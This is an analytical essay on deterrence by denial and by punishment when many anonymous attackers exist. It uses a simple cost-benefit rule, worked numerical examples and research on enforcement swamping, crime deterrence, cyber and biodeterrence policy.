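# Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment when many people can attack

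## The attacker's decision and two ways to change it

Deterrence is the attempt to discourage an attack by changing what the would-be attacker expects to result from it. Strategists usually distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial aims to convince adversaries "that they cannot achieve their objective", in the words of Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025), an explainer from a Washington think tank. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the attack without making the attack less likely to succeed. A shop relies on denial when it fits a steel shutter and on punishment when it installs a camera and regularly prosecutes thieves, and many shops combine the two.

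Cold War strategists developed both ideas for a handful of states that knew one another well. It is much less clear how effective either strategy is when thousands of strangers can cheaply get the means to do serious harm.

### Where the distinction came from

The terms "denial" and "punishment" come from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, a Princeton University monograph of January 1959. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) made them part of a wider theory of how a government should weigh deterring an attack against preparing to fight one. The original meanings were narrowly military. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, denial meant the capability to stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment meant the threat of nuclear retaliation. Snyder did not think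 the two could be separated with absolute sharpness, and some cases are hard to classify.

The distinction between denial and punishment is older than the terms. Austin Long's history of deterrence research at RAND, *From Cold War to Long War* (2008), quotes a 1958 definition by the RAND analyst William Kaufmann that covers both. In it, the defender shows either that it can protect what the attacker wants or that it can make the attacker lose more by taking it than it is worth. Long also cites Thucydides, in whose history Hermocrates of Syracuse says that fear does not stop anyone who expects to gain from a war.

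For most of history, the same forces could both deter an attack and fight it off. According to Kirkus Reviews, Snyder's starting point was that the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons separated these two functions. A country's bombers can destroy enemy cities even if they cannot protect its own. Nuclear weapons also raised the standard for defence. Stopping nine bombers in ten would have been a great success against conventional bombs, but if the bombers carry hydrogen bombs, the tenth still destroys a city. Long calls denial "unpromising" in these conditions, particularly once intercontinental missiles arrived.

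American officials had the argument again in the 1960s, when they debated whether to build a defence against ballistic missiles. State Department historians record widespread agreement inside the government that no such system could fully protect the country. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, further objected in his *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson that if an American system seriously weakened the Soviet ability to retaliate, the Soviet Union would enlarge its missile force, and "we would be no better off than we were before". The United States had itself responded to Soviet defences by spending about $1.2 billion over five or six years on devices to help its missiles get through them.

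Policymakers therefore came to prefer punishment to denial. The political scientist Joseph Nye writes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that denial lost much of its importance in the nuclear era, and that this is why people tend to define deterrence mainly as punishment. Theorists followed policymakers. Reviewing the 2021 essay collection *Deterrence by Denial* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Richard Marsh observes that Cold War theorists wrote a rich literature on punishment but left the theory of denial underdeveloped. The preference for punishment rested on facts about nuclear weapons, above all that they were nearly impossible to stop, so it gives little guidance on weapons that a decent defence can stop.

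### Deterring an attack and defending against one

Snyder also distinguished deterrence from defence, which are easy to confuse because the same equipment often serves both. Witteried quotes his definitions in full in *A Strategy of Flexible Response* (1972). Deterrence works on the enemy's intentions to make an attack less likely, while defence works on the enemy's capability to reduce the damage if an attack comes anyway. A nuclear missile aimed at a distant city may deter very well but defends nothing. A secret stockpile of vaccine will save lives in an epidemic but cannot discourage an attacker who has never heard of it. Denial can serve both purposes. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out that the power to deny helps a state fend off an attack and also influences the attacker's calculations beforehand.

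In the 1950s the United States came close to relying on deterrence without defence. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, announced that the country would "depend primarily upon a great capacity to retaliate". Dulles assumed that local armies could not hold off Communist land forces, and that trying to match those forces would bankrupt the United States. Witteried, a US Army officer, thought the doctrine reasonably effective in Western Europe, where the stakes were high enough to make a nuclear threat believable. Elsewhere the threat was weak, because everyone could see that a president facing a small or ambiguous attack would have to either start a nuclear war or give way. The Kennedy administration replaced the doctrine with Flexible Response, which funded conventional forces that could fight at lower levels. McNamara also separated the two functions in nuclear planning,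 calling the deterrent "assured destruction" and the defence "damage limitation".

The distinction matters more as attackers multiply. Nye notes that the United States has aimed to prevent nuclear attack entirely, and has so far succeeded, whereas much hostile activity in cyberspace resembles crime, which governments deter only imperfectly. Where some attacks are certain to happen, a defensive measure that deters nobody may still be worth adopting for the harm it prevents. A threat of punishment that fails to deter an attack does nothing for that attack's victims, although carrying out the threat may discourage the next attack.

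### The decision rule

Long gives a widely used definition of deterrence as the manipulation of an adversary's estimate of costs and benefits. That estimate can be written as one line. A person considering an attack will go ahead if

pB > C + qF

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the penalty. The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the expected cost, and C stands there without a probability in front of it because the attacker pays it whatever happens.

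Denial shrinks the left side. It usually lowers p by making the attack likely to fail, but it can also lower B by making success worth less. Nye gives the example of Pearl Harbor, which Japan might have judged less worthwhile to attack had it better understood how well the United States could recover. Punishment enlarges the right side by raising q or F.

Suppose that success is worth 100 units to the attacker and that trying uses resources worth 10. The attack has a 50% chance of working and a 10% chance of bringing a penalty of 200.

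| Case | Expected gain, pB | Expected cost, C + qF | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.5, q = 0.1 | 50 | 10 + 20 = 30 | Yes |
| Denial: p falls to 0.2 | 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 | No |
| Punishment: q rises to 0.25 | 50 | 10 + 50 = 60 | No |

Either strategy can deter the attacker by itself, by pushing the success rate p below 0.3 or the punishment rate q above 0.2. Smaller changes to both can also work together. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.15, both sides equal 40, so any further fall in p or rise in q deters the attack. How far one strategy must go also depends on the other. With no prospect of punishment (q = 0), denial has to bring p below 0.1 instead of 0.3.

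Yamashita reproduces a similar rule from the political scientist Alexander George, in which the attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation, multiplied by everything the attacker would then lose, exceeds the chance of no retaliation multiplied by the gain. George's version uses only one probability because it assumes the attacker either suffers retaliation or collects the prize. That describes an invasion fairly well but a burglary badly, since a burglar may fail and get away, or succeed and go to prison a month later. The rule above keeps p and q separate to allow for these outcomes.

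Yamashita also includes a table comparing punishment and denial, based on Snyder's 1959 monograph. Nuclear punishment is terrible but relatively unlikely, since a government will hesitate to retaliate against an enemy that can answer in kind. The losses an attacker would suffer from a denial force are smaller, more probable and easier to estimate. In terms of the rule, Cold War punishment combined a modest q with an enormous F. Under the rule, a larger F can offset a smaller q, so a one in a hundred chance of losing 2,000 counts the same as a one in ten chance of losing 200, though real attackers may not weigh the two equally.

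The rule makes two questionable assumptions. It values doing nothing at zero, though for some attackers it is worth much less. In the denial case above, the attack has an expected value of minus 10, which is still better than doing nothing for somebody who expects to lose 30 that way, even if their appetite for risk is unchanged. The rule also ignores attitudes to risk. Long cites experiments in behavioural economics which suggest that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them when they face a loss.

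The rule also assumes that people will be punished only if they attack. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed that a threat has to come with a credible promise that the harm will not follow if the other side complies. People who expect the penalty whether or not they attack have no reason to count it against attacking, so qF drops out of their comparison.

### What the attacker believes

Every term in the rule is the attacker's estimate. Suppose the defender in the example has quietly improved its defences, so that the true chance of success is 0.2, but the attacker still believes it is 0.5. The attacker goes ahead, so deterrence has failed, even though the defence will stop the attack four times in five. Mistaken beliefs can also help the defender. Nye repeats an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which the British feared that Germany would wipe out London at the start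 of a world war. Jervis uses the term self-deterrence for the resulting caution, which came from a largely imaginary danger.

This is probably the most serious difficulty for denial as a deterrent. Martin Libicki, a specialist in cyberwar, argues in a chapter Marsh praises that an attacker can learn whether a computer system is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. Much of the effort and expense of such an attack also comes early, in preparation. By the time the attacker decides whether to go ahead, the decision depends on confidence in those preparations, and the true quality of the defence may hardly affect it. Libicki concludes that the prospects for deterrence by denial in cyberspace are dim.

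Denial still has defensive value under this argument, since a good defence stops an attack whether or not the attacker expected the defence. But a strong defence does not necessarily deter. Marsh similarly complains that the 2021 volume's chapters on Israeli and Japanese missile defence describe the defences in some detail but never connect them to an enemy's decision to hold back. Evidence of that connection is hard to find, because an attack that someone decided against usually leaves no trace.

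Threats of punishment also depend on what the attacker believes, though here uncertainty can help the defender. An attacker who has covered its tracks cannot know how good the defender's investigators are, so Nye thinks some deterrence is possible even when attribution (establishing who carried out the attack) is imperfect.

### Diffuse attackers

The rule describes one attacker, but a defender may face many at once, each making a separate calculation. Long's list of possible adversaries after the Cold War includes insurgents, terrorists, tribal groups, criminals and militias as well as rival states. Diffuse attackers, as the term is used here, are numerous, cheaply equipped, hard to identify and varied in motive. Each of these properties changes a different part of the rule, or the same part for a different reason.

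The number of attackers mainly affects q, because police forces, courts and intelligence agencies can pursue only so many cases. When attacks exceed that capacity, each attacker's chance of punishment falls, an effect known as enforcement swamping. Nye reports that the Pentagon alone counted more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial. The number of attackers also changes what counts as success for the defender. If a million people are able to attack, a deterrent that dissuades 999 in every thousand still leaves a thousand who will.

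Cheap equipment lowers C. In cyberspace, as Nye points out, an attacker can write a few lines of malicious code or buy them on the dark web. Buying may also raise p, since a good tool lets an unskilled customer use some of its maker's skill. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, where barriers to entry have kept the number of states that have them to nine.

The difficulty of identifying attackers lowers q further, and would do so even if there were only one attacker and no limit on the number of investigators. William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Nye concludes that denial becomes more important, because a defence can stop an attacker without anyone knowing who it is. That is right about how denial works, but it leaves out how much harder denial becomes. If the cost of trying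 in the earlier example falls from 10 to 1 and the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.01, the expected cost of an attack drops from 30 to 3. A defender who could previously deter by holding the success rate just under 30 percent now has to hold it under 3 percent.

Attackers have different motives, so B and F vary from one attacker to another. An extortionist wants money and would hate to go to prison. A vandal may want very little and give up at the first obstacle, while someone who expects to die in the attack has almost no F. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, told a reporter that the cyberattacks he worried about would come from renegade states with "nothing to lose", and individuals can be in that position too. Each improvement in p or q therefore deters some of the attackers, generally the least eager, and there is no threshold at which deterrence starts to work. If the chance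 of success is 0.2 and the expected cost is 30 for everyone, only those who value success at more than 150 will attack.

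## Where denial ends and punishment begins

Denial lowers the left side of the decision rule, pB > C + qF, and punishment raises the penalty term, qF. C, the cost of trying, doesn't clearly belong to either. Many measures raise C and also make an attack more likely to fail, and some of them hurt the attacker directly. These awkward cases are worth sorting out because only some of the measures keep working when attackers are numerous and anonymous.

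### Measures that strain the definitions

An electric fence keeps intruders out, which lowers p, and hurts anyone who touches it, which raises C. The pain resembles a punishment, but nobody has to catch the intruder or decide to retaliate. Weapons often have both effects too. An anti-tank missile, for example, stops an advance by destroying the tank. *Deterrence by delivery of arms*, an article on NATO's support for Ukraine, classes the promise of further deliveries as denial, because its purpose was to persuade Russia that fighting on would not bring victory. Politicians described the aid as both denial and punishment. Olaf Scholz, then German chancellor, wanted Vladimir Putin to realise that he could not break Ukraine's defences, while Estonia's foreign minister, Urmas Reinsalu, spoke of a "price tag" that would threaten Putin's hold on power.

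A dye pack hidden in a bundle of banknotes combines denial and punishment. It ruins the money, which lowers B, and it stains the thief, which raises q by helping the police.

Fast recovery lowers only B. Being able to restore files from a backup within an hour doesn't make a company harder to break into. In the earlier example, with a 50% chance of success and an expected cost of 30, the attack is no longer worthwhile once B falls from 100 to below 60. How far B falls depends on the attacker's motive. Backups take away much of an extortionist's leverage but do nothing against a spy who wants to read the files. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) reports that terrorism researchers have widened the definition of denial to include this kind of resilience.

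Screening is harder to classify. A supplier that refuses suspicious orders lowers p, since an attacker who cannot get the material cannot carry out the attack, and raises C for anyone who then has to look elsewhere. But refusals may deter very few people. Suppose the attacker in the example must first buy a material, placing an order costs 1 extra unit, and the supplier refuses 60% of such orders. Once the attacker has the material, the attack is worth 50 − 30 = 20. Placing the order is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7, so the attacker still places it, and screening stops 60% of attacks without deterring anyone.

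Now suppose the supplier reports refused orders, and each report carries a 10% chance of the 200-unit penalty. This lowers the order's expected value by 0.6 × 20 = 12, to minus 5, so the attacker does not place it. A screen that only refuses orders is therefore mainly a defence, and much of a screen's deterrent effect may come from the risk of punishment that reporting adds.

When police seize a criminal group's servers before the group has used them, the planned attack fails regardless of what the group believes. The deterrence scholar Alex Wilner, in a chapter of Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, excludes such cases from deterrence, writing that "Defeat is not deterrence", because a defeated opponent has no choice left to make. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, finds a similar division in American military doctrine. "Annihilation"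 makes an enemy helpless to resist, while "erosion" convinces it that accepting terms will hurt less than fighting on. These roughly match what Schelling called brute force and coercion.

Seizure is brute force against the group that loses its servers, but it can deter other groups. Groups that expect the same treatment have to pay for spare equipment, which raises C, and may doubt that their plans will survive, which lowers p. If police seize the servers in response to an earlier attack, the seizure also punishes that attack. Sin raises the same difficulty about targeted killing. A government may use it simply to weaken a terrorist group or to influence what the group decides next, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which.

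Arrest also has two effects. Andenaes (1966), in *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment*, distinguishes the effects of punishment on the person punished, which include incapacitation, from its effects on everyone else. A hacker who spends five years in prison without a computer isn't deciding whether to attack, so no term of the rule describes this effect. Everyone else may revise their estimate of q. If police jail 10 of 1,000 active attackers, incapacitation removes 1% of attackers, and more than 1% of attacks if those 10 were unusually active. The deterrent effect depends on what the other 990 conclude about their own chances of being jailed.

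### Spoiling an attacker's standing

Wilner has proposed an emerging third kind of deterrence, by "de-legitimization", which attacks the beliefs that justify violence rather than threatening punishment or failure. His main example is al-Qaeda. Islamic law largely treats suicide as a sin, so a group that uses suicide attacks has to explain why they are acceptable. If clerics whom its recruits respect reject the explanation, some recruits may refuse to carry out attacks, and supporters may turn away. Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* also gives delegitimization, entanglement and reputation their own headings.

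Delegitimization, though, changes terms that are already in the decision rule. It lowers B for a recruit who stops believing that he will die a martyr. It lowers p for an organisation that loses recruits, and Wilner's own 2011 definition gives the aim as reducing the challenger's "probability of achieving his goals". A leader who fears that a massacre will disgust the group's supporters faces a penalty after the attack, which is qF, although it comes from the supporters rather than the defender. Argument and publicity are new as means, and this may well justify a separate name for people planning a campaign. Delegitimization gives the defender very few options against a lone attacker who has no supporters to lose and no doctrine to defend.

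### Whether denial is deterrence at all

Some theorists don't count denial as deterrence. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argues that to deter literally means to stop someone by frightening them, and that only the ability to punish does this. A strong defence can also dissuade an attacker, but Waltz calls that dissuasion by defence and concludes that "Purely defensive forces provide no deterrence". His example of such a defence is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications of the 1930s, which were meant to convince the Germans that an attack on them would fail.

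The disagreement is partly about the word "deterrence". Waltz accepts that people may decide not to attack a strong position, and describes an ideal world in which defences are so clearly strong that nobody tries. Most later writers call that decision deterrence. Wilner and his co-editor Andreas Wenger, quoted in *Deterrence by delivery of arms*, answer the point about fright by saying that denial deters "through the fear of failure" and punishment through the fear of pain. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, adds that criminologists recognise the same thing in would-be criminals, who often pass over a target because they think it offers a worse chance of success, and greater drawbacks and risks, than their other options.

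This reply seems right. A steel door deters a burglar who sees it and decides to walk away, but it only defends against one who attacks it for an hour and cannot open it. Whether a defence deters therefore depends on particular people's decisions, and a quiet period is not enough to establish that it does. Kirchofer's main case was Israel's border with Gaza. In 2017 he described it as mostly quiet and credited denial with a significant part of Israel's success in managing Hamas. In October 2023 Hamas broke through that border and killed about 1,200 people.

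In an older way of thinking about denial, the attacker's beliefs matter much less. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, traces two traditions. The coercion tradition, which includes Schelling and Snyder, developed around nuclear weapons after 1945. Its members see denial as a way to change an opponent's mind by frustrating their aims, so they usually advise making denial visible. The control tradition goes back to naval writers such as Alfred Thayer Mahan and Julian Corbett, for whom denial meant disrupting an enemy's communications at sea. In this tradition, the aim is to limit what the enemy can do, and surprise is welcome.

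The two traditions can disagree about whether a measure is denial. As Zilincik points out, a society that recovers quickly from terrorism frustrates the terrorist's objectives but leaves the terrorist as free to act as before. Resilience is therefore denial in the coercion tradition but not in the control tradition. Secretly seizing a server is denial only in the control tradition, because it limits what the attacker can do but isn't meant to change anyone's mind. Zilincik warns that if experts call every useful measure denial, the word will lose its meaning.

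### Cost infliction as a middle category

An electric fence deters by denial but also imposes a cost on anyone who touches it, so the traditional contrast, in which punishment imposes costs and denial removes benefits, does not hold. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023) argues that costs play a significant role in denial too, and proposes sorting strategies by whether the means are offensive and whether the deterrer threatens to use them before or after the unwanted act. Seizing a server before an attack would then count as offensive and early, retaliation as offensive and late, and a wall as non-offensive and early. This scheme separates seizure from retaliation, which a division by costs alone would not do. It is less informative about what a defender needs to know. A wall works on people the defender has never heard of, while police have to find a server before they can seize it.

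Some of the confusion comes from treating lost gains as costs. Wilner writes that denial "raises the cost of action by stripping away desired gains". But a gain that the attacker no longer expects is a smaller pB, and counting it as a higher cost as well would count it twice. The distinction matters because a lower chance of success takes more away from attackers who value success more, so it can deter some people whom a higher cost would not. In the example, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves the attacker 10 units short of a worthwhile attack (20 against 30), and so does raising C from 10 to 40 (50 against 60). Somebody who values success at 140 would give up after the cut in p (28 against 30) but would still attack after the rise in C (70 against 60).

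Even so, very eager attackers may accept poor odds. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a review in *per Concordiam* of Wilner and Wenger's essay collection, quotes the editors as saying that this is why strategists "often add a cost element by linking denial to punishment". The added cost might be the pain of the fence or a prison sentence. These differ greatly when attackers are diffuse, because only the prison sentence depends on catching somebody. It therefore makes sense to group the cost C with denial when the attacker incurs it simply by trying.

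### Disruption and diminishment

The most recent attempt to add to the list comes from biological weapons policy. On 12 March 2026 the US National Defense University and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency presented a new framework for deterring biological attack to more than 100 senior officials (Tune, 2026, *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*). Later that month DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argued in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that denial "is by itself insufficient" and proposed adding disruption and diminishment. Both work at the university, and DiEuliis co-wrote the framework, but they express their own views in the essay.

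Disruption means interfering with, delaying, degrading or preventing an adversary's attempt to develop biological weapons. Examples include intercepting materials, controlling exports, imposing sanctions and attacking the computer systems that support the work. Diminishment means reducing the adversary's capacity over time, for instance by restricting access to specialised reagents, high-containment laboratory equipment and advanced sequencing machines, or by using visa controls to limit the flow of expertise. The two overlap a good deal, and sanctions appear under both headings. The main difference seems to be whether a measure interrupts a particular effort or gradually reduces the adversary's ability to mount one at all.

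The proposed disruption measures look new largely because DiEuliis and Giordano define denial narrowly, as medical countermeasures, disease surveillance and managing the consequences of an attack, and object that all of this is reactive. Snyder's definition has no such limit, since p falls whether the vaccine works or the attacker never obtains the pathogen. DiEuliis and Giordano write that disruption deters by increasing the "cost, complexity, burden and risk" of pursuing the weapons. Increasing cost, complexity and burden raises C or lowers p, so most of the proposal is denial applied earlier. But risk may include the risk of getting caught, and sanctions against people for what they have already done are punishment.

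The proposal is still a useful reminder that a defender can act well before an attack reaches its target. But its tools work better against some attackers than others. Sanctions on a country's biotechnology sector may slow a government programme but will hardly affect someone who is already trained and works in an ordinary laboratory at home. Screening orders for materials can affect both. DiEuliis and Giordano also warn that such pressure may drive the work further into hiding or hinder legitimate research.

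### A working classification

From here on, denial means discouraging an attack by lowering p or B, or by raising the part of C that an attacker incurs just by trying. It includes access control, which keeps materials, tools or expertise from would-be attackers. Punishment means discouraging an attack through the penalty that somebody imposes for it (qF). Incapacitation removes a particular attacker's ability to act, and deters only people who expect it to happen to them too. A single measure can fall into more than one of these categories.

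| Measure | What it changes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Defence that injures the attacker | Lowers p, raises C | Denial |
| Fast recovery | Lowers B | Denial |
| Screening of buyers | Lowers p, raises C; reporting raises q | Denial, plus punishment if suppliers report buyers |
| Seizure of servers before use | Stops the owner's attack; lowers p and raises C for others who expect seizure | Incapacitation of the owner, denial for others |
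| Arrest and imprisonment | Removes the prisoner; raises q for others | Incapacitation of the prisoner, punishment for others |
| Loss of standing with supporters | Lowers B for recruits and p for the group; raises qF for leaders who fear a backlash | Denial for recruits and the group, punishment for leaders |

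## How the cost of punishment grows with the number of attackers

A threat of punishment costs little when everybody believes it, because nobody attacks and the police and courts have no cases to handle. When the threat fails, they have to investigate, prosecute and punish each attack, which is expensive. The cost of punishment therefore depends on how many people attack, and only indirectly on how many could. A fully credible threat can deter a million people for not much more than it costs to deter a thousand.

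A threat that is slightly too weak to deter people costs much more than one that deters them, because it has to be carried out. The attacker in the first example stands to gain 40 after costs and faces a penalty of 200, so he holds back only if the chance of punishment, q, is above 20%. Suppose there are 1,000 such people and the police can set q at any level. At 10%, everyone attacks and 100 people are punished. At 19%, everyone still attacks and 190 are punished. At 21%, nobody attacks, so nobody is punished. Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), a report to the US Department of Justice on crime control, also finds that the strictest regime can inflict the least punishment and a slightly laxer one the most. If people differ in how much they want to offend, the number of punishments rises and falls gradually as q increases, instead of dropping at a single point.

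Real police forces cannot choose q so freely, because they can pursue only so many cases.

### Enforcement swamping

Enforcement swamping reinforces itself because, as Kleiman explains, each fall in the risk of punishment attracts more offenders, who lower the risk further unless enforcement resources grow just as fast. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, justify assuming a fixed capacity by arguing that enforcement depends mainly on staff, whom agencies cannot hire at short notice. A tax inspector may be committed to auditing every return that claims more than $100,000 in deductions, but cannot do so in a year when unusually many people claim that much.

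The policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer used game theory and computer simulations to study deterrence when the authorities can't punish everyone, in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). Kleiman illustrates the logic with a two-person game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob face a rule that costs $10 to obey, with a $15 penalty for breaking it, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If Al alone breaks the rule, he is certain to lose $15, so he would rather obey. If both break it, each has an even chance of being punished, so his expected loss is $7.50, less than the cost of obeying. Al moves first and can foresee that Bob will copy a violation, so both break the rule and one of them pays the $15 penalty.

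Kleiman writes that "a convincing threat never has to be carried out". If the authorities could punish two people per round, both would obey and neither would be punished.

### Two stable states

The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose the attackers again have 40 to gain and 200 to lose, and the police can punish 100 people a month, picked at random from those who attack. If 400 people attack in a month, each has a 25% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of 50, which is more than the gain. As some of them realise this and stop, the risk to the others rises until nobody attacks. If 600 attack, the chance is about 17% and the expected penalty is 33, which is less than the gain. People who held back would do better to join in, and as they do, the risk falls further until everybody attacks.

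The tipping point is 500 attacks, where the expected penalty is exactly 40. Below 500, each fall in attacks leads to a further fall, and above 500, each rise leads to a further rise. Universal restraint and universal attack are both stable because nobody gains by being the only one to change.

The tipping point stays at 500 however many people are able to attack, which is bad news for the defender as their number grows.

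| With capacity for 100 punishments a month | 1,000 potential attackers | 10,000 potential attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous attacks that tip the system | 500 | 500 |
| Share of potential attackers | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of punishment if everyone attacks | 10% | 1% |
| Capacity needed to stop everyone attacking | More than 200 | More than 2,000 |

Deterrence collapses if half of 1,000 potential attackers attack at once, but with 10,000 it takes only one in twenty, and a new tool or a shared grievance might be enough to prompt that many to attack. Kleiman concedes that a low-crime state is vulnerable to people who agree to offend together, but thinks offenders seldom coordinate so deliberately. The rarity of such coordination is less reassuring when only a small share of potential attackers need to act at the same time.

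Stopping widespread attacks takes much more capacity than preventing them. Once all 10,000 people are attacking, the police need to be able to punish more than 2,000 of them a month to make attacking unprofitable. They need this capacity only temporarily, since the original 100 will be enough after the attacks stop. One of Kleiman and Kilmer's main results is that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips the system. Slightly more than double the usual capacity would be enough to stop 1,000 attackers, but stopping 10,000 would require more than twenty times the usual capacity, which few governments could provide even for a month.

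A smaller crackdown may work briefly because people misjudge the odds of being caught. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review of the psychological evidence, describes a publicised campaign against drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers learned that the risk of detection was still low. Offending then returned to its earlier level. Misjudgement can also protect a defender for some time after enforcement has become overstretched, because people will not act on a fall in q that they have not noticed. Online forums where attackers compare experiences probably shorten that delay.

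### A minority that punishment does not deter

Suppose 5% of the 10,000 potential attackers will attack whatever the penalty. These 500 are enough to bring the system to its tipping point. A 501st attacker would face a chance of punishment just under 20% and an expected penalty just under 40, which is less than the gain from attacking. The expected penalty falls further with each additional attacker. The other 9,500 therefore have reason to attack, although the threat would have deterred all of them if the 500 had not existed.

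The same 5% does not have this effect in a population of 1,000, because the police can punish all fifty attackers and anyone thinking of joining them still faces certain punishment. Deterrence depends on the number of undeterrable attackers relative to the capacity to punish. In this example, the police must be able to punish more than one fifth of the undeterrable attackers to keep everyone else deterred, so if the population grows tenfold, this minimum capacity does too.

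Even a population that stays below the tipping point can require a lot of policing. If 4% are undeterrable, 400 people attack every month, and a newcomer faces a nearly 25% chance of punishment. That deters the others, but the police are working at full capacity, and another 100 attackers would push the population past the tipping point.

Incapacitating attackers by imprisoning them might gradually shrink the undeterrable group. Tyler reports Kleiman's estimate that incapacitation lowers the general crime rate by only around 6%, since somebody else usually takes over the criminal opportunity, as happens when police jail a drug dealer. That may be too pessimistic for attackers with unusual motives, because nobody takes their place. But police have to find the undeterrable attackers. If all 10,000 people are attacking and police catch 100 at random, only about five of the 100 will be undeterrable,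 and most of the prison places will go to people whom a better-enforced threat would have stopped.

### Raising the penalty

If q has fallen, a government can try to compensate by raising the penalty F. The economist Gary Becker gave the classic argument for doing so in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He points out that if offenders care only about the product qF, a government can save money on police and courts by lowering q and raising F to match. Taken to its limit, the argument favours catching very few offenders and punishing them extremely harshly.

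In the example, where the police can punish 100 people a month, a penalty above 400 would deter each of 1,000 people even if all the others attacked. With 10,000 people, the penalty would have to be above 4,000, twenty times the original. On paper this is much cheaper than hiring twenty times as many detectives. Becker noticed that it is also politically attractive, because cutting the police budget visibly saves money and tougher sentences seem to make up for the cut.

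Real offenders do not respond as this argument requires. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from a review of the research that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, exposed people with felony records to much longer federal sentences for gun crimes, with no apparent effect on gun homicide. In Florida, offending hardly changes at 18, when young people move to the much harsher adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among a comparable group with one. But the prison terms of 25 years or more probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented.

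Short punishments can work well when they are nearly certain. Nagin cites a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of a brief jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. It seems that a penalty has to be unpleasant to deter, but that making a long one longer adds little. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of the economic literature, likewise finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

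Becker knew that judges commonly believed the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and he explained this by supposing that offenders like risk. If they do, a tiny chance of a huge penalty is no longer the best policy in his model. Kleiman explains it differently: many offenders are impulsive, badly informed and much more concerned about tomorrow than about ten years from now.

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary crime, and people who spend months planning an attack may be less impulsive. Tyler writes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not for those committed in the heat of the moment. Even so, the review describes the effects of deterrence as generally weak, and cites the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect. If that threshold applied to the attackers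 in the example, the tipping point would fall from 500 attacks to about 333.

Longer sentences are meant to compensate for limited capacity to punish, but they can also use up that capacity. Hahn (2025), in *Swift and Certain Punishment*, points out that they fill prison cells, so fewer people can receive them if resources stay constant. If cells are the bottleneck, doubling every sentence halves the number of people the state can imprison. The product qF does not change, so deterrence is no stronger. Becker's remedy helps only if the shortage is in detection or prosecution.

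If every attack carries the maximum penalty, someone who has decided to attack has no reason to choose a less harmful one. A lower penalty for moderate offences gives that person a reason, but also tempts people who would otherwise have done nothing. Bond and Hagerty compare these effects in a model with two potential offenders and the capacity to punish only one. In the model, when a crime wave has overwhelmed enforcement, some reduction in the penalty for moderate offences always does more good than harm. When crime is low, the maximum penalty is often better. Maximum penalties for all offences are therefore least suitable during a crime wave, although public demand for them is likely to be greatest then.

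### Concentrating on a few offenders at a time

A defender who cannot increase capacity can still change how to use it. In the game with Al and Bob, the authorities could announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al is then certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, so he obeys. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he would be punished too, and he also obeys. The authorities prevent both violations without punishing anyone, even though they have the capacity to punish only one person.

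Kleiman extends the idea to a car park where 1,000 commuters park illegally and a single attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If the attendant picks cars at random, each driver has only a 10% chance of a $30 fine, which on average costs less than paying $10 to park legally. If the attendant always starts at the front, drivers in the first 100 spaces are sure of a ticket and soon stop parking there. The attendant can then ticket cars further back, so the area where a ticket is certain gradually spreads across the car park. Any order of priority would work, as long as drivers can tell when it applies to them.

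The same method could in principle let police who can punish only 100 people a month deter all 10,000 attackers. The police name 400 people and announce that they will pursue attackers on this list before any others. Even if all 400 ignore the warning, each has a 25% chance of being punished, so each does better to stop. The police can then add another 400 names, keeping the first 400 on the list. After 25 rounds the list covers everyone.

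Undeterrable attackers again undermine this result. If they make up 5% of each 400-person list, 20 people per list keep attacking. If the police promise to punish every listed person who attacks, they run out of capacity after five lists, or 2,000 people. Promising a 25% chance of punishment would let them cover 8,000 people, but would use all their capacity.

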